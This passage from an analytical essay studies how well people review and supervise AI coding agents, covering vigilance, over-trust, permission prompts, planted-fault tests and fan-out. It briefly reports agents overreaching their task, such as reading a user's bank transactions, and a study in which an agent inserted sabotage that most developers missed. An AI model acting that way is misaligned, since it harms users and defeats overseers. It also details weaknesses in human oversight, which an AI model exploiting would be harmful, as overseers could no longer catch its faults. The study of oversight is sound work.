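*m* × *f*(*T*/*m*),

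give each of those tasks equal time, and drop the others. For code review, *f* can stand for the detection rate. The next table applies the rule to the 60 changes, assuming that 20 minutes catches 70% of faults and 40 minutes catches 85%.

| Minutes per change | Changes read | Faults that pass if ten minutes catches 40% | Faults that pass if ten minutes catches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 60% | 80% |
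| 20 | 30 | 65% | 65% |
| 40 | 15 | 79% | 79% |

If each extra minute of review catches fewer faults than the last, reviewers catch the most faults by spreading their time equally over everything. Bartolucci and Vivo assume this kind of diminishing return, with the chance of missing an error falling exponentially towards a floor as review time increases. Under that assumption, if 20 minutes of review catches 70% of faults, skimming for ten minutes catches at least 45%.

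The other possibility is an S-shaped curve, on which detection stays low at first, then rises steeply and levels off. Srivastava and colleagues take this shape from psychological models of how people decide between two alternatives. It is plausible for code too, because a reviewer may need several minutes to work out what a change is for. A review that stops too early is then mostly wasted, and it can be better to skip some changes completely. If tasks also lose value while they wait, the operator should spend less time on each one as that loss grows, but only down to a certain point. Below that point, it is better to drop the task than to review it very briefly.

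The choice also depends on which faults a quick look finds. Skimming is better than it appears in the table if reviewers notice the worst problems first, and worse if ten minutes is enough to find misspelt labels but not a flaw in how the code handles passwords.

Real changes aren't identical either, and a reviewer can often guess which are risky. Bartolucci and Vivo work out what a reviewer should do with such a guess when every minute of checking delays the rest of the queue. The reviewer should check a draft only if the chance that it contains an error exceeds

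cost of reviewer time ÷ (reviewer's skill × loss from an escaped error).

The reviewer checks only drafts whose apparent risk of error is above a threshold, and spends more time on the riskier ones. As the queue gets busier, each check delays more waiting work, so the threshold rises and the drafts still above it get less time than before. In one illustration, risky drafts become more common, which adds to the congestion, and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. A draft with a 25% chance of error would be checked before the rise but not after it.

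Reviewers can therefore check less without being lazy or careless. *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun, 2013) reaches a similar result for diagnostic services, where another test improves accuracy but delays everyone else. The provider should settle for less certainty as congestion grows, and should sometimes give a diagnosis that the test results point against. But these policies are best only for the costs used to calculate them. Under the threshold formula, a firm that counts only half the loss from an escaped error will tolerate twice the risk before it checks anything, if the cost of reviewer time stays the same.

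### Where the queue model fails

The formula 1/(μ − λ) treats the review rate μ as fixed, but reviewers can change their speed. *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (2022) models an operator whose time per task depends on how thoroughly they work and on their mental state, including stress and workload. People working through a queue typically speed up when the load rises, and some slow down again if it stays high for long. Experiments on reviewers under load have to measure how much they miss when they hurry, but *Flow-by-Flow* cites one piece of evidence from patent offices. After promotions that cut the hours allowed per application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

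A short queue is therefore poor evidence of good review. If the five reviewers respond to 60 changes by spending slightly under ten minutes on each, the backlog stays manageable, and a manager who looks only at waiting times and merged changes would conclude that the team had doubled its productivity. The manager would at least notice if the backlog grew.

Changes also differ in difficulty. An average review time of 20 minutes might combine a five-minute text correction with a two-hour database change. The formula with *v* accounts for the effect of this variation on waiting times, but not for how reviewers respond to it. If they take the easy changes first, the average wait falls, but the difficult changes, which may most need careful review, wait longest.

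The most serious problem for a software team may be that reviewers aren't interchangeable. Suppose 24 changes arrive a day, eight of them to the payment system, which only one of the five reviewers understands. Each reviewer can handle six changes a day, so the payment queue grows by two a day, even though the team as a whole is at 80% utilisation and the other four reviewers are at 67%. If one of those four also approves payment changes, the queue shrinks, but a reviewer who doesn't know the code will probably catch fewer faults. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore define capacity as the time of the scarcest group of reviewers, often senior staff, rather than everyone's total hours. They expect AI to relieve junior staff of routine work while giving senior staff more work to check, but their model doesn't yet represent the two groups separately. An output cap based on team-wide figures, such as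 the 30 changes a day, would have the same weakness.

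## How reviewers' checking changes under load

The queue calculations assumed that every 20-minute review catches 70% of faults. But the detection rate depends on how long reviewers have been working, how fast they read, how much they trust the author and how often faults turn up. Reviewers work longer sessions and read faster when they have more agents to check. As agents improve, faults become rarer and reviewers trust the agents more easily. Much of the evidence predates AI agents and comes from radar screens, X-rays and code written by people, so how well it applies to agents varies.

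### Watching for too long

In the Second World War, airborne radar operators on long flights over the Bay of Biscay looked for blips that might be German submarines. According to *Workload Transition*, a National Academies volume, they missed more of these blips the longer a watch went on, even though they were thoroughly trained and had an obvious reason to try. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

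Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank white face, one step a second. The pointer skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, and they had to report each skip. As Shalev recounts in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, people missed many more skips after the first half hour and didn't recover during the session. A half-hour break restored their performance completely. A phone message urging them to try harder also improved it sharply, but warning them to be on high alert while an aircraft crossed a supposed danger zone had no effect.

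Psychologists still disagree about why people miss more signals the longer they keep watch. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research and describes three possible explanations. Watchers may get worse at telling signals from non-signals, grow more reluctant to report doubtful signals, or stop looking for stretches at a time. The third is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the first two, because watchers respond less often in both cases.

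Following an agent's session log for hours is fairly similar to Mackworth's task. Reading a pull request is less similar, because the code stays on the screen and the reviewer can take a break or reread a line. The vigilance research therefore gives more reason to worry about live monitoring than about inspecting finished work.

### Missing what is rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for targets in simulated baggage X-rays. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets missed rose four-fold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

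In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% in the later session.

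Signal detection theory, the framework that Klein and Feltmate use for vigilance, explains how this can happen without any loss of skill. Suppose every item gives the reviewer some feeling of suspicion. Among harmless items, the feeling varies around 0, and among faulty ones around *s*, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The reviewer objects when the suspicion exceeds a threshold, *k*. Then

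detection rate = 1 − Φ(*k* − *s*)

false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(*k*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. If a share *p* of items are faulty, and a missed fault costs the same as a false alarm, the reviewer does best with

*k* = *s*/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/*s*.

For a reviewer with *s* = 2, this gives:

| Share of items that are faulty | Best threshold | Faults caught | Harmless items rejected |
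|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 32% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |

The value of *s* is invented, but the pattern is general. The reviewer is equally skilled in every row and behaves sensibly, given the assumption about how bad each kind of error is. If a missed fault were 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold in the 5% row would return to 1 and the reviewer would catch 84% of faults. Developers may set the threshold too high because rejecting a command interrupts their own work immediately, while the damage from a bad command may come later or hurt somebody else.

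*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) also treats the effect as a shift in the threshold for reporting. The effect has been hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including pairing searchers and forcing slower responses. Only one worked, which was to mix in bursts of common targets with feedback, and it also raised false alarms.

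Reviewers can therefore catch a smaller share of an agent's faults as its work improves. By the table's figures, if 5% of 1,000 changes are faulty, about 34 of the 50 faults get through review. If the agent improves and only 1% are faulty, nine of the ten get through. The company is better off because its code has far fewer faults, but the agent's effective autonomy has risen from 68% to 90%.

### Trusting the machine

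*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, each with a suggested rating supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

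Experience helped, but even the experts got more than half of those cases wrong. The suggestions were simulated, and a real product might be wrong less often. Fewer errors could make over-trust worse, because a long run of good suggestions builds more credibility than ten do.

Reviewers can over-trust an agent even without a heavy workload, though a reviewer with 60 changes to clear has more reason to accept the agent's account of them. Reviewers can also find their over-trust hard to notice. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, Anthropic, October 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 specialists in causal inference analysed data with a coding agent and recommended a policy. Each of four analytical decisions had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with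 the 50% expected by chance. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's talking points and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

Neither option was a mistake, so the trial doesn't measure how often reviewers catch mistakes. An expert with no strong view might reasonably take the agent's advice. But the trial does suggest that reviewers can sincerely report that they judged independently when the agent largely settled the decision, so asking them whether they defer won't reveal much.

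### Reading too fast

*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, by developers using the Personal Software Process, in which programmers record their own time and defects. The process recommends reviewing no more than 200 lines of code an hour. Reviews at or below that rate found more than half of the defects in the code.

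At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer covers about 67 lines in 20 minutes. The invented team of five, with a total of ten hours of review time a day, could read 2,000 lines a day. Karpathy's example of an instant 1,000-line change would use half of that. The 70% detection rate in the earlier examples also looks optimistic unless the changes are short.

These developers were reviewing their own small programs, so the best rate for reviewing someone else's code in a large project may well differ. Careful programmers may also both read more slowly and find more faults, which would make speed seem to matter more than it does. Wolfe's experiments with forced slower responses showed that slowing down doesn't always help. It helps a reviewer who hasn't had time to understand the code, but probably does less for one who understands it and isn't expecting a fault.

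### One dangerous command

A coding agent's permission prompts combine rarity, repetition and trust. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a controlled test of how well people check such prompts, as part of its case for making auto mode the default in Claude Code.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. Anthropic also tested the same commands on the classifier that vets actions in auto mode.

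The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers rejected six that it allowed. The rest of the comparison follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

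If a person and the classifier both had to approve each command, they would have stopped 943 of the dangerous ones, or 89.6%. That is just over half a percentage point more than the classifier would have stopped alone. As Willison points out, the classifier would still have let through about 11% of the dangerous commands.

In this test, every dangerous command went to a person whose approval the agent needed, so coverage was 100%. Effective autonomy was still 86% because people reviewed very little, despite the strict permission setting.

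Testers also rejected fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit may explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Some of the drop could come from testers who click through quickly, since they may reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Fatigue or habit built up during the session can't be the main problem, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands near the start.

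Because each tester had only one command, it is unclear whether everyone notices about one dangerous command in seven, or a careful minority notices nearly all of them and the rest almost none. A company could improve review a great deal by choosing the right reviewers in the second case, but would have to change the task in the first.

The testers may have been careless because they weren't working in their own code and had nothing of their own to lose, or more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic doesn't report how often they rejected harmless commands, so we can't tell whether the 13.6% reflects poor judgement or a high threshold for objecting. The company was also justifying a product change that lets its agents run longer without interruption, so it would be valuable for outsiders to replicate the study with developers working on their own projects.

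The classifier's 89% may not hold in ordinary use either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. It describes auto mode as arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action. In August, the company still recommended personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

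People can do much better than 13.6% in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a professional software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and spending. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

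Part of the difference is probably because out-of-bounds actions were rarer in Anthropic's study, where they appeared in one prompt in a whole session, compared with 39% of the actions in Yan's. Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language, the session had only 18 of them, and they involved different kinds of harm. Participants were selective about those harms, with 88% allowing an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight and 21% allowing a public post that the user was travelling.

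### Which unit to review

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Some of this difference may arise because people think about plans and click through prompts, but some must have other causes. Most single commands are harmless, so approving nearly all of them is correct, and a user may reject a safe plan because it isn't what they wanted. Neither figure therefore measures how often users catch harmful actions.

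Reviewers may also check plans better because plans give them more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that abstract plans and previews of file changes give the approver the most information, while raw one-line commands, the most common format in practice, give the least. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking prompt to run setup.py. Approving it authorises whatever code the file contains, which the prompt doesn't show.

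Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describe paying more attention when a request is risky, unexpected or in an unfamiliar setting. But their checks are often narrow. Of those surveyed, 31.8% check the named file, and 25.2% focus on the command or title. Some also pay less attention when the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. Limiting permissions this way is a reasonable way to save attention, as long as the sandbox actually contains the agent.

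Too many prompts can reduce coverage as well as detection, because people turn the prompts off. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* partly attributes 105 of the 290 problem reports it analyses to user review. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent approve everything automatically, and in 31 the prompts were uninformative.

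Reviewers who get fewer prompts don't necessarily check each one more carefully. Another group in Yan's study first set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action: allow, ask or never. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and then saw about 11 prompts instead of 18. Yet they approved 67% of the out-of-bounds actions they saw, compared with 40% for people who decided on every action, and felt no less in control. Perhaps having set the rules made them feel protected. The comparison is imperfect because actions they had already banned never reached them, and Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment.

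Reviewers may use the same attention better by checking fewer, larger units. In Yan's study, the people who decided on every action took about eight seconds per action. At that pace, 100 prompts take 13 minutes, which is enough time to read a plan properly and think about what is missing from it. For the invoice bug, a developer could check the plan before the agent starts and the code changes before they merge, and ignore the test runs in between. Checking only the plan isn't enough because the agent may depart from it, and any irreversible action along the way, such as deleting customer records, still needs its own check.

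### Code that gets a warm reception

Even the finished change can contain a fault that only someone who knows the whole project would see. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines one such problem, new code that repeats code already in the project. If an agent fixes the invoice bug by writing a second function to calculate tax, somebody may update only one of the two the next time the tax rules change.

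The researchers analyzed 617 pull requests from crewAI, a software project with a lot of agent activity. They used a model that represents the meaning of code as numbers, so two functions that do the same job count as similar even if they are worded differently. Each pull request's score was the highest similarity between any function it added and any function already in the project, excluding functions that had only been moved or renamed. Agents' pull requests averaged 0.2867 and people's averaged 0.1532. Conventional measures, such as code complexity, differed little between the two groups.

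Huang and colleagues ran an automated emotion classifier over review comments on 3,858 pull requests in Python projects. Comments on agents' work were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while comments on people's work contained more anger, disgust, fear and surprise. They infer that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant, so duplicated code builds up unnoticed.

The duplication result is more convincing than the claim that reviewers overlook duplication. Reviewers may see no point in being angry with a machine, and a neutral comment can still ask for the duplicate to be removed. The emotion classifier was also trained on general English and may misread technical remarks. Even the duplication result comes from a single project, and scoring pull requests by their highest similarity tends to give higher scores to those that add more functions. To show that reviewers overlook duplication,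 someone would have to check whether they asked for its removal less often when an agent wrote it.

Reviewers could easily miss duplicated code. If a change adds a tax function when another file already has one, the diff shows only the new function, so the reviewer has to know that the old one exists to notice the duplication.

### What a supervisor has to keep in mind

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Mitchell and colleagues, argues that supervising an agent requires such knowledge, in the form of a mental model of what the agent is doing and why. The user has to build this model from the agent's written reasoning, its plans, its choice of tools, the inputs it gives them and its exchanges with other software. This information arrives quickly and in pieces, and the user has to keep up with it while pursuing the goal they started the agent for.

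Under that load, people take shortcuts. The paper cites research reporting that experienced developers assume an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. These assumptions save time and are often right, but the first fails when the agent departs from its plan, and the second when the tests don't cover the fault.

The paper's larger claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". This claim builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: as a machine does more, its operators get less practice and are less prepared for the rare moments when they have to step in. A developer who has spent a year approving changes to the payment system without writing any may no longer know the system well enough to spot a bad change. Mackworth's watchers recovered after half an hour's rest, but rest won't restore a developer's knowledge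 of the code.

Mitchell and colleagues add that poor review could affect how agents are trained. If developers train models on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans. This mechanism is plausible, but the paper presents it as a risk and doesn't demonstrate it in a deployed agent.

The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as a plan unfolds, and that agents are changing too fast for habits to settle. This explains why adapting would be hard, but doesn't show that people fail to do it. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often than newcomers, which fits adaptation at least as well as a decline in checking, and some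 firms appear to have made review more thorough since agents arrived. The paper's evidence comes from other kinds of automation and from early studies of AI use, and some of it is self-reported. A direct test would follow the same reviewers over months of supervising agents and measure what share of known faults they catch.

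## Ways to measure review capacity

Review capacity is the amount of output reviewers can check per unit of time at a stated detection rate, so measuring it requires both a speed and a detection rate. Speed is easy to measure because the software that hosts pull requests timestamps every submission, approval and merge. Measuring the detection rate takes deliberate work, such as planting known faults or re-examining changes that reviewers have already approved.

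### Volume and delay

The simplest measures come straight from the timestamps, plus some estimate of the hours people spend reviewing.

| Measure | Calculation | What it misses | Ways to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes per reviewer-hour | Changes reviewed ÷ hours of review | Size, difficulty and faults missed | Split large changes into small ones, or skim |
| Lines per reviewer-hour | Changed lines reviewed ÷ hours of review | Difficulty and faults missed | Count machine-generated files that nobody reads |
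| Waiting time | Time from submission to a person's first response | What happens after the response | Post a quick placeholder comment |
| Backlog | Changes awaiting review at a fixed time each week | Their size and age | Close old changes, or approve them unread |

The hypothetical team of five reviews 30 changes in ten hours in total, or three per reviewer-hour. If that rate rose to six, the cause could be better tools, smaller changes or less careful review, and the rate alone can't show which.

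Lines per hour can also mislead because people can read code much faster than they can review it. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi et al., 2026) cites an estimate that coding agents write 140–200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20–40. Even 20 lines a minute is 1,200 an hour, six times the maximum of 200 that the Personal Software Process recommends for review. If a team's rate rises from 200 lines an hour to 1,200, the team may just be reading the code instead of reviewing it.

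Averages of waiting time often leave out changes that are still waiting. If ten changes merged this week after a day each and five others have sat untouched for three weeks, the average time to merge is one day. Recording the age of the oldest open change is an easy way to fix this.

### Coverage

Coverage is easy to calculate once a team has decided what counts as a review. If 600 changes merge in a month and 540 of them have an approval or comment from a person, coverage is 90%. If the team excludes 120 of those because the only person who looked at them was the developer who had asked the agent for the change, coverage is 420 out of 600, or 70%.

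It is defensible either to count the developer who invoked an agent as a reviewer or to leave them out. The developer didn't write the code and may read it critically, but they wrote the instructions and are badly placed to notice a mistake in them. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that agents' pull requests on GitHub get either more or less independent review than people's, depending on whether this developer counts as a reviewer. A team should probably record both shares, one with the developer counted and one without. It should also leave out comments by bots, which they point out can inflate the apparent effort.

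Neither share is the same as *c*, which counts only the faulty changes. Anyone can raise recorded coverage to 100% by clicking "approve" on everything, so the recorded share is best treated as an upper limit.

### Depth

A team can estimate how much attention a review got by dividing the minutes spent or the number of human comments by the lines changed. These figures are better for detecting a cursory review than for confirming a careful one. Nobody reviews a 1,000-line change in eleven seconds, but a reviewer who had it open for an hour may have spent little of that time reading it.

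Even active involvement can be shallow. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people described long exchanges with an AI in which they hardly thought about the content. One said that you stop caring what commands the AI gives as long as it reaches the goal. Another noticed the lapse only when the AI cited an article that didn't exist. The number of review comments is no more reliable as a measure, because a reviewer with a target to meet can always comment on trivial details such as spacing.

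Another measure of depth is the share of changes that reviewers send back. If a share *p* of changes are faulty, reviewers catch a share *d* of those, and they also reject a share *f* of the sound ones, then

share sent back = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

If 5% of an agent's changes are faulty, and reviewers catch 70% of the faulty changes and reject 3% of the sound ones, they send back 6.4% of all changes. If the agent improves until only 1% of its changes are faulty, they send back 3.7%, even though they are just as careful as before. The share would also fall if reviewers stopped paying attention. To tell which happened, the team has to know how many changes were faulty.

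### Planting known faults

One way to measure review capacity is to add known faults to ordinary-looking changes, send them through the usual queue, and count how many the reviewers catch. Whoever runs the test also has to keep a list of the planted faults and block them from merging, or the test will damage the product.

If reviewers catch a share *d* of *n* planted faults, the usual 95% margin of error is

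1.96 × √(*d* × (1 − *d*) ÷ *n*).

A team that catches 21 of 30 planted faults has a measured detection rate of 70%, with a margin of error of about 16 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 86%. Halving the margin takes four times as many faults. Anthropic's test of permission prompts had 1,053 testers and a margin of only about two points, but few teams could plant faults on that scale. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 70% to 60%, a team would need roughly 350 planted faults before the fall and another 350 after it. For an ordinary team, planting faults will therefore reveal a large drop in checking but not a small one.

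The same test can separate coverage from detection. Suppose reviewers caught 21 of the 30 planted faults and never opened the changes containing three of the others. Then coverage, *c*, is 27/30, or 90%, and detection, *d*, is 21/27, or 78%. Their product is 70%, so effective autonomy is 30%. From *c* and *d*, the team can tell whether to work on getting more changes opened or on reading them better.

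The margin of error is valid only if each planted fault is an independent trial with the same chance of being found. If one reviewer is assigned 20 of the 30 faults, the test mostly measures that reviewer's performance. The margin of error also doesn't account for whether the planted faults resemble real ones, which I suspect matters more.

Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers working with coding agents, in which 94% failed to notice sabotage that the agent had inserted. Deliberate sabotage with a plausible cover story is much harder to spot than a misspelt label, so a detection rate applies only to the kind of fault tested. One solution is to test reviewers on real faults. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes experiments by Briand and colleagues in which professionals inspected requirements documents containing 15 to 29 defects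 each. The researchers had taken these defects from the documents' own history and put them back. A software team could do the same with last year's bugs. It should include bugs that reviewers caught as well as bugs that reached customers, because faults that reviewers have already missed are probably harder to spot than average.

Planting faults also makes faults more common, and people catch a larger share of common targets than of rare ones. If 30 of a team's 600 monthly changes are faulty and a manager adds 30 more, the faulty share nearly doubles, from 5% to 9.5%, and the test will probably overstate the share of faults that reviewers normally catch. Adding ten a month for three months, much as Evans and colleagues spaced out their mammograms, raises the faulty share only to 6.6%.

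Managers can game a planted-fault test by choosing easy faults, and reviewers can game it by warning each other or by rejecting anything doubtful. A reviewer who rejects every change catches 100% of the faults, so the team has to record the share of sound changes rejected as well as the share of faults caught.

### Comparing two reviewers

A team can also estimate how many faults it missed without planting any. Suppose Ana and Ben review the same code separately. Ana finds 20 faults, Ben finds 15, and ten of these are the same. Ana found ten of Ben's 15, which suggests that she finds about two thirds of all faults. If her 20 are two thirds of the total, there are about 30. In general,

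estimated total = Ana's faults × Ben's faults ÷ faults in common.

Together the two reviewers found 25 different faults, so they probably missed about five. This method is called capture-recapture, and ecologists use it to estimate animal populations from how many marked animals turn up in a later catch. Chapman's version adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result, which here gives an estimated total of 29.5 faults. It also works when the reviewers find no faults in common.

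The estimate assumes that Ana and Ben work independently, that all faults are about equally easy to find, and that somebody can tell when two comments describe the same fault. Unequal difficulty is the most serious problem. If the code has 10 obvious faults, which everybody finds, and 50 subtle ones, of which each reviewer finds a fifth, Ana and Ben will find 20 each, with 12 in common on average. The formula then gives a total of 33, which would mean they missed about five faults, when they actually missed 32.

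*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) lists versions of the method that allow faults to differ in difficulty, reviewers to differ in skill, or both. These versions need more data, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates. Four full reviews of one change would be too much work to do routinely, but perhaps reasonable as an occasional check on code that handles payments.

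Reviewers who read each other's comments first agree more, which makes the code look cleaner than it is. The method also covers only code that both reviewers have read, so it provides no information about changes that nobody opened.

### Auditing approved changes

A random audit can estimate the fault rate among approved changes. An auditor picks approved changes at random, whether or not anyone really read them, and examines each one slowly. If the auditor finds no faults in *n* changes, the fault rate among approved changes is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 300 changes that limit is 1%, because if 1% of approved changes were faulty, a random sample of 300 would contain no faulty changes only about 5% of the time.

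The 1% limit assumes a random sample and an auditor who misses nothing. If the auditor catches only 70% of faults, the limit rises to about 1.4%. A manager can game an audit by choosing easy changes for the sample, and an auditor who originally approved the changes has a reason to overlook their faults.

When an audit does find faults, it gives an estimate of effective autonomy without separate figures for *c* and *d*:

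effective autonomy = faults that got through ÷ (faults caught + faults that got through).

Suppose the team of five handles 7,200 changes in a year, each with at most one fault. Reviewers catch 252 faulty changes and let the other 6,948 changes through. An audit of 300 of these finds five with faults, which suggests that about 116 of the 6,948 are faulty. Effective autonomy is then 116 ÷ (116 + 252), or just over 31%. Because the audit found only five faulty changes, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to just over 50%. At 40 minutes per change, auditing 25 changes a month takes almost 17 hours, or 8% of the time the team has for review.

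An easier calculation uses faults that turn up later instead of the audit. *Defect Management Strategies in Software Development* (2012) calls this measure defect removal efficiency, which is the number of defects removed at a given stage divided by the total of those and any found afterwards. It starts at 100%, before anyone has had time to find more defects, and falls as bug reports arrive. It is therefore most inflated for recent work and for products whose users don't report bugs.

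### How many agents one person can supervise

Planted faults and audits suit finished work. A developer with several agents running at once also has to notice when one of them needs help, and researchers who study robots have a measure for how many a person can handle. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call it fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

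*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defines neglect time as how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below some threshold. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to bring it back to its best performance. If an agent runs for 45 minutes and then needs 15 minutes of checking, the person can check three other agents while it runs. The fan-out, or number of agents one person can oversee, is therefore four.

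This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the agents are identical and independent and that the person never stops working. Each agent takes up 15 minutes of every hour, so four bring utilisation to 100%. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which operators did significantly worse above 70% utilisation. Staying below that level would limit the person to two agents, since three would take 75%.

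A higher fan-out doesn't necessarily mean more checked work. Olsen and Goodrich note that a robot's neglect time increases if it drives more slowly. Likewise, if an agent took 90 minutes instead of 45 over the same task, fan-out would rise from four to seven, but the person would still check one task every 15 minutes. With the 45-minute agent, cutting each check from 15 minutes to five does increase the number of tasks checked and raises fan-out to ten, even if the person checks carelessly and misses errors.

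Neglect time is hard to measure for an agent because a struggling agent may look busy. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that moves quickly towards its target and into a dead end. An agent can spend 45 minutes building on a misunderstanding from the first minute. The length of Claude Code's turns is a rough substitute, but Anthropic points out that turns also get shorter when better models finish the same work faster or helper agents work in parallel, so a shorter turn can mean that the agent is doing more by itself.

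Interaction time is also hard to observe, since much of it is thinking. Olsen and Goodrich suggest measuring fan-out directly and calculating interaction time from it. Researchers can add robots until performance stops improving, or give a person more robots than they can handle and count how many are working acceptably on average. If a developer can manage 2.5 agents that each run for 45 minutes, then each agent takes 45 ÷ 1.5 = 30 minutes of attention, even if the developer seems to spend only 15 on it.

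### Waiting and switching

Some of that hidden cost is waiting. Cummings and Mitchell add it to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

An agent waits when the person is busy with another agent or hasn't noticed that it needs something. An average wait of seven and a half minutes reduces the fan-out in the example from four to three.

Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a bombing mission. Of the total time drones spent waiting for attention, 63% in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones passed without the person realising that the drone needed them. Accounting for waiting time lowered the estimate of how many drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The smallest reduction was with software that armed and fired by itself unless the person objected within 30 seconds. The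 worst results came from software that recommended schedule changes, because people became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Switching takes time as well. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that regaining context is the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. Cummings and Mitchell couldn't measure it separately, because their software recorded when an operator clicked on a drone, but not when the operator understood its situation. If a developer needs five minutes to remember what an agent was doing, the calculation in the example becomes 45 ÷ (15 + 5 + 7.5) + 1, or about 2.6 agents.

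Recent studies of AI agents find numbers in this range. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly run coding agents in parallel, and eight of them typically ran three sessions at once. The developers described the same problems as the drone operators. Agents waited on questions that nobody had seen, and one developer couldn't remember or find what they had told an agent in another window.

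The researchers then built a tool that plans the work, logs each session and shows which agents need attention. Sixteen developers tried short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, the average peak number of agents rose from 2.3 to 3.25 and developers completed tasks 63% faster. They didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The tasks left out code review, so the study measures how many agents a person can start and keep track of, which may be more than they can check.

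Big Medium's *When Using AI Leads to Brain Fry* quotes a study with a similar plateau. Productivity rose when employees went from one AI tool to two, rose less with a third, and dipped after that. But people who use four tools may have different jobs from people who use one.

Usage logs are weaker evidence about supervision. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) counts how many Codex agents (OpenAI's coding agents) each user had working at the same time, and reports that 28.6% of users at OpenAI reached five or more during a week in June. The count records each user's peak and includes any overlap longer than 30 seconds, so it would include someone who ran five agents together for a minute and checked none of them.

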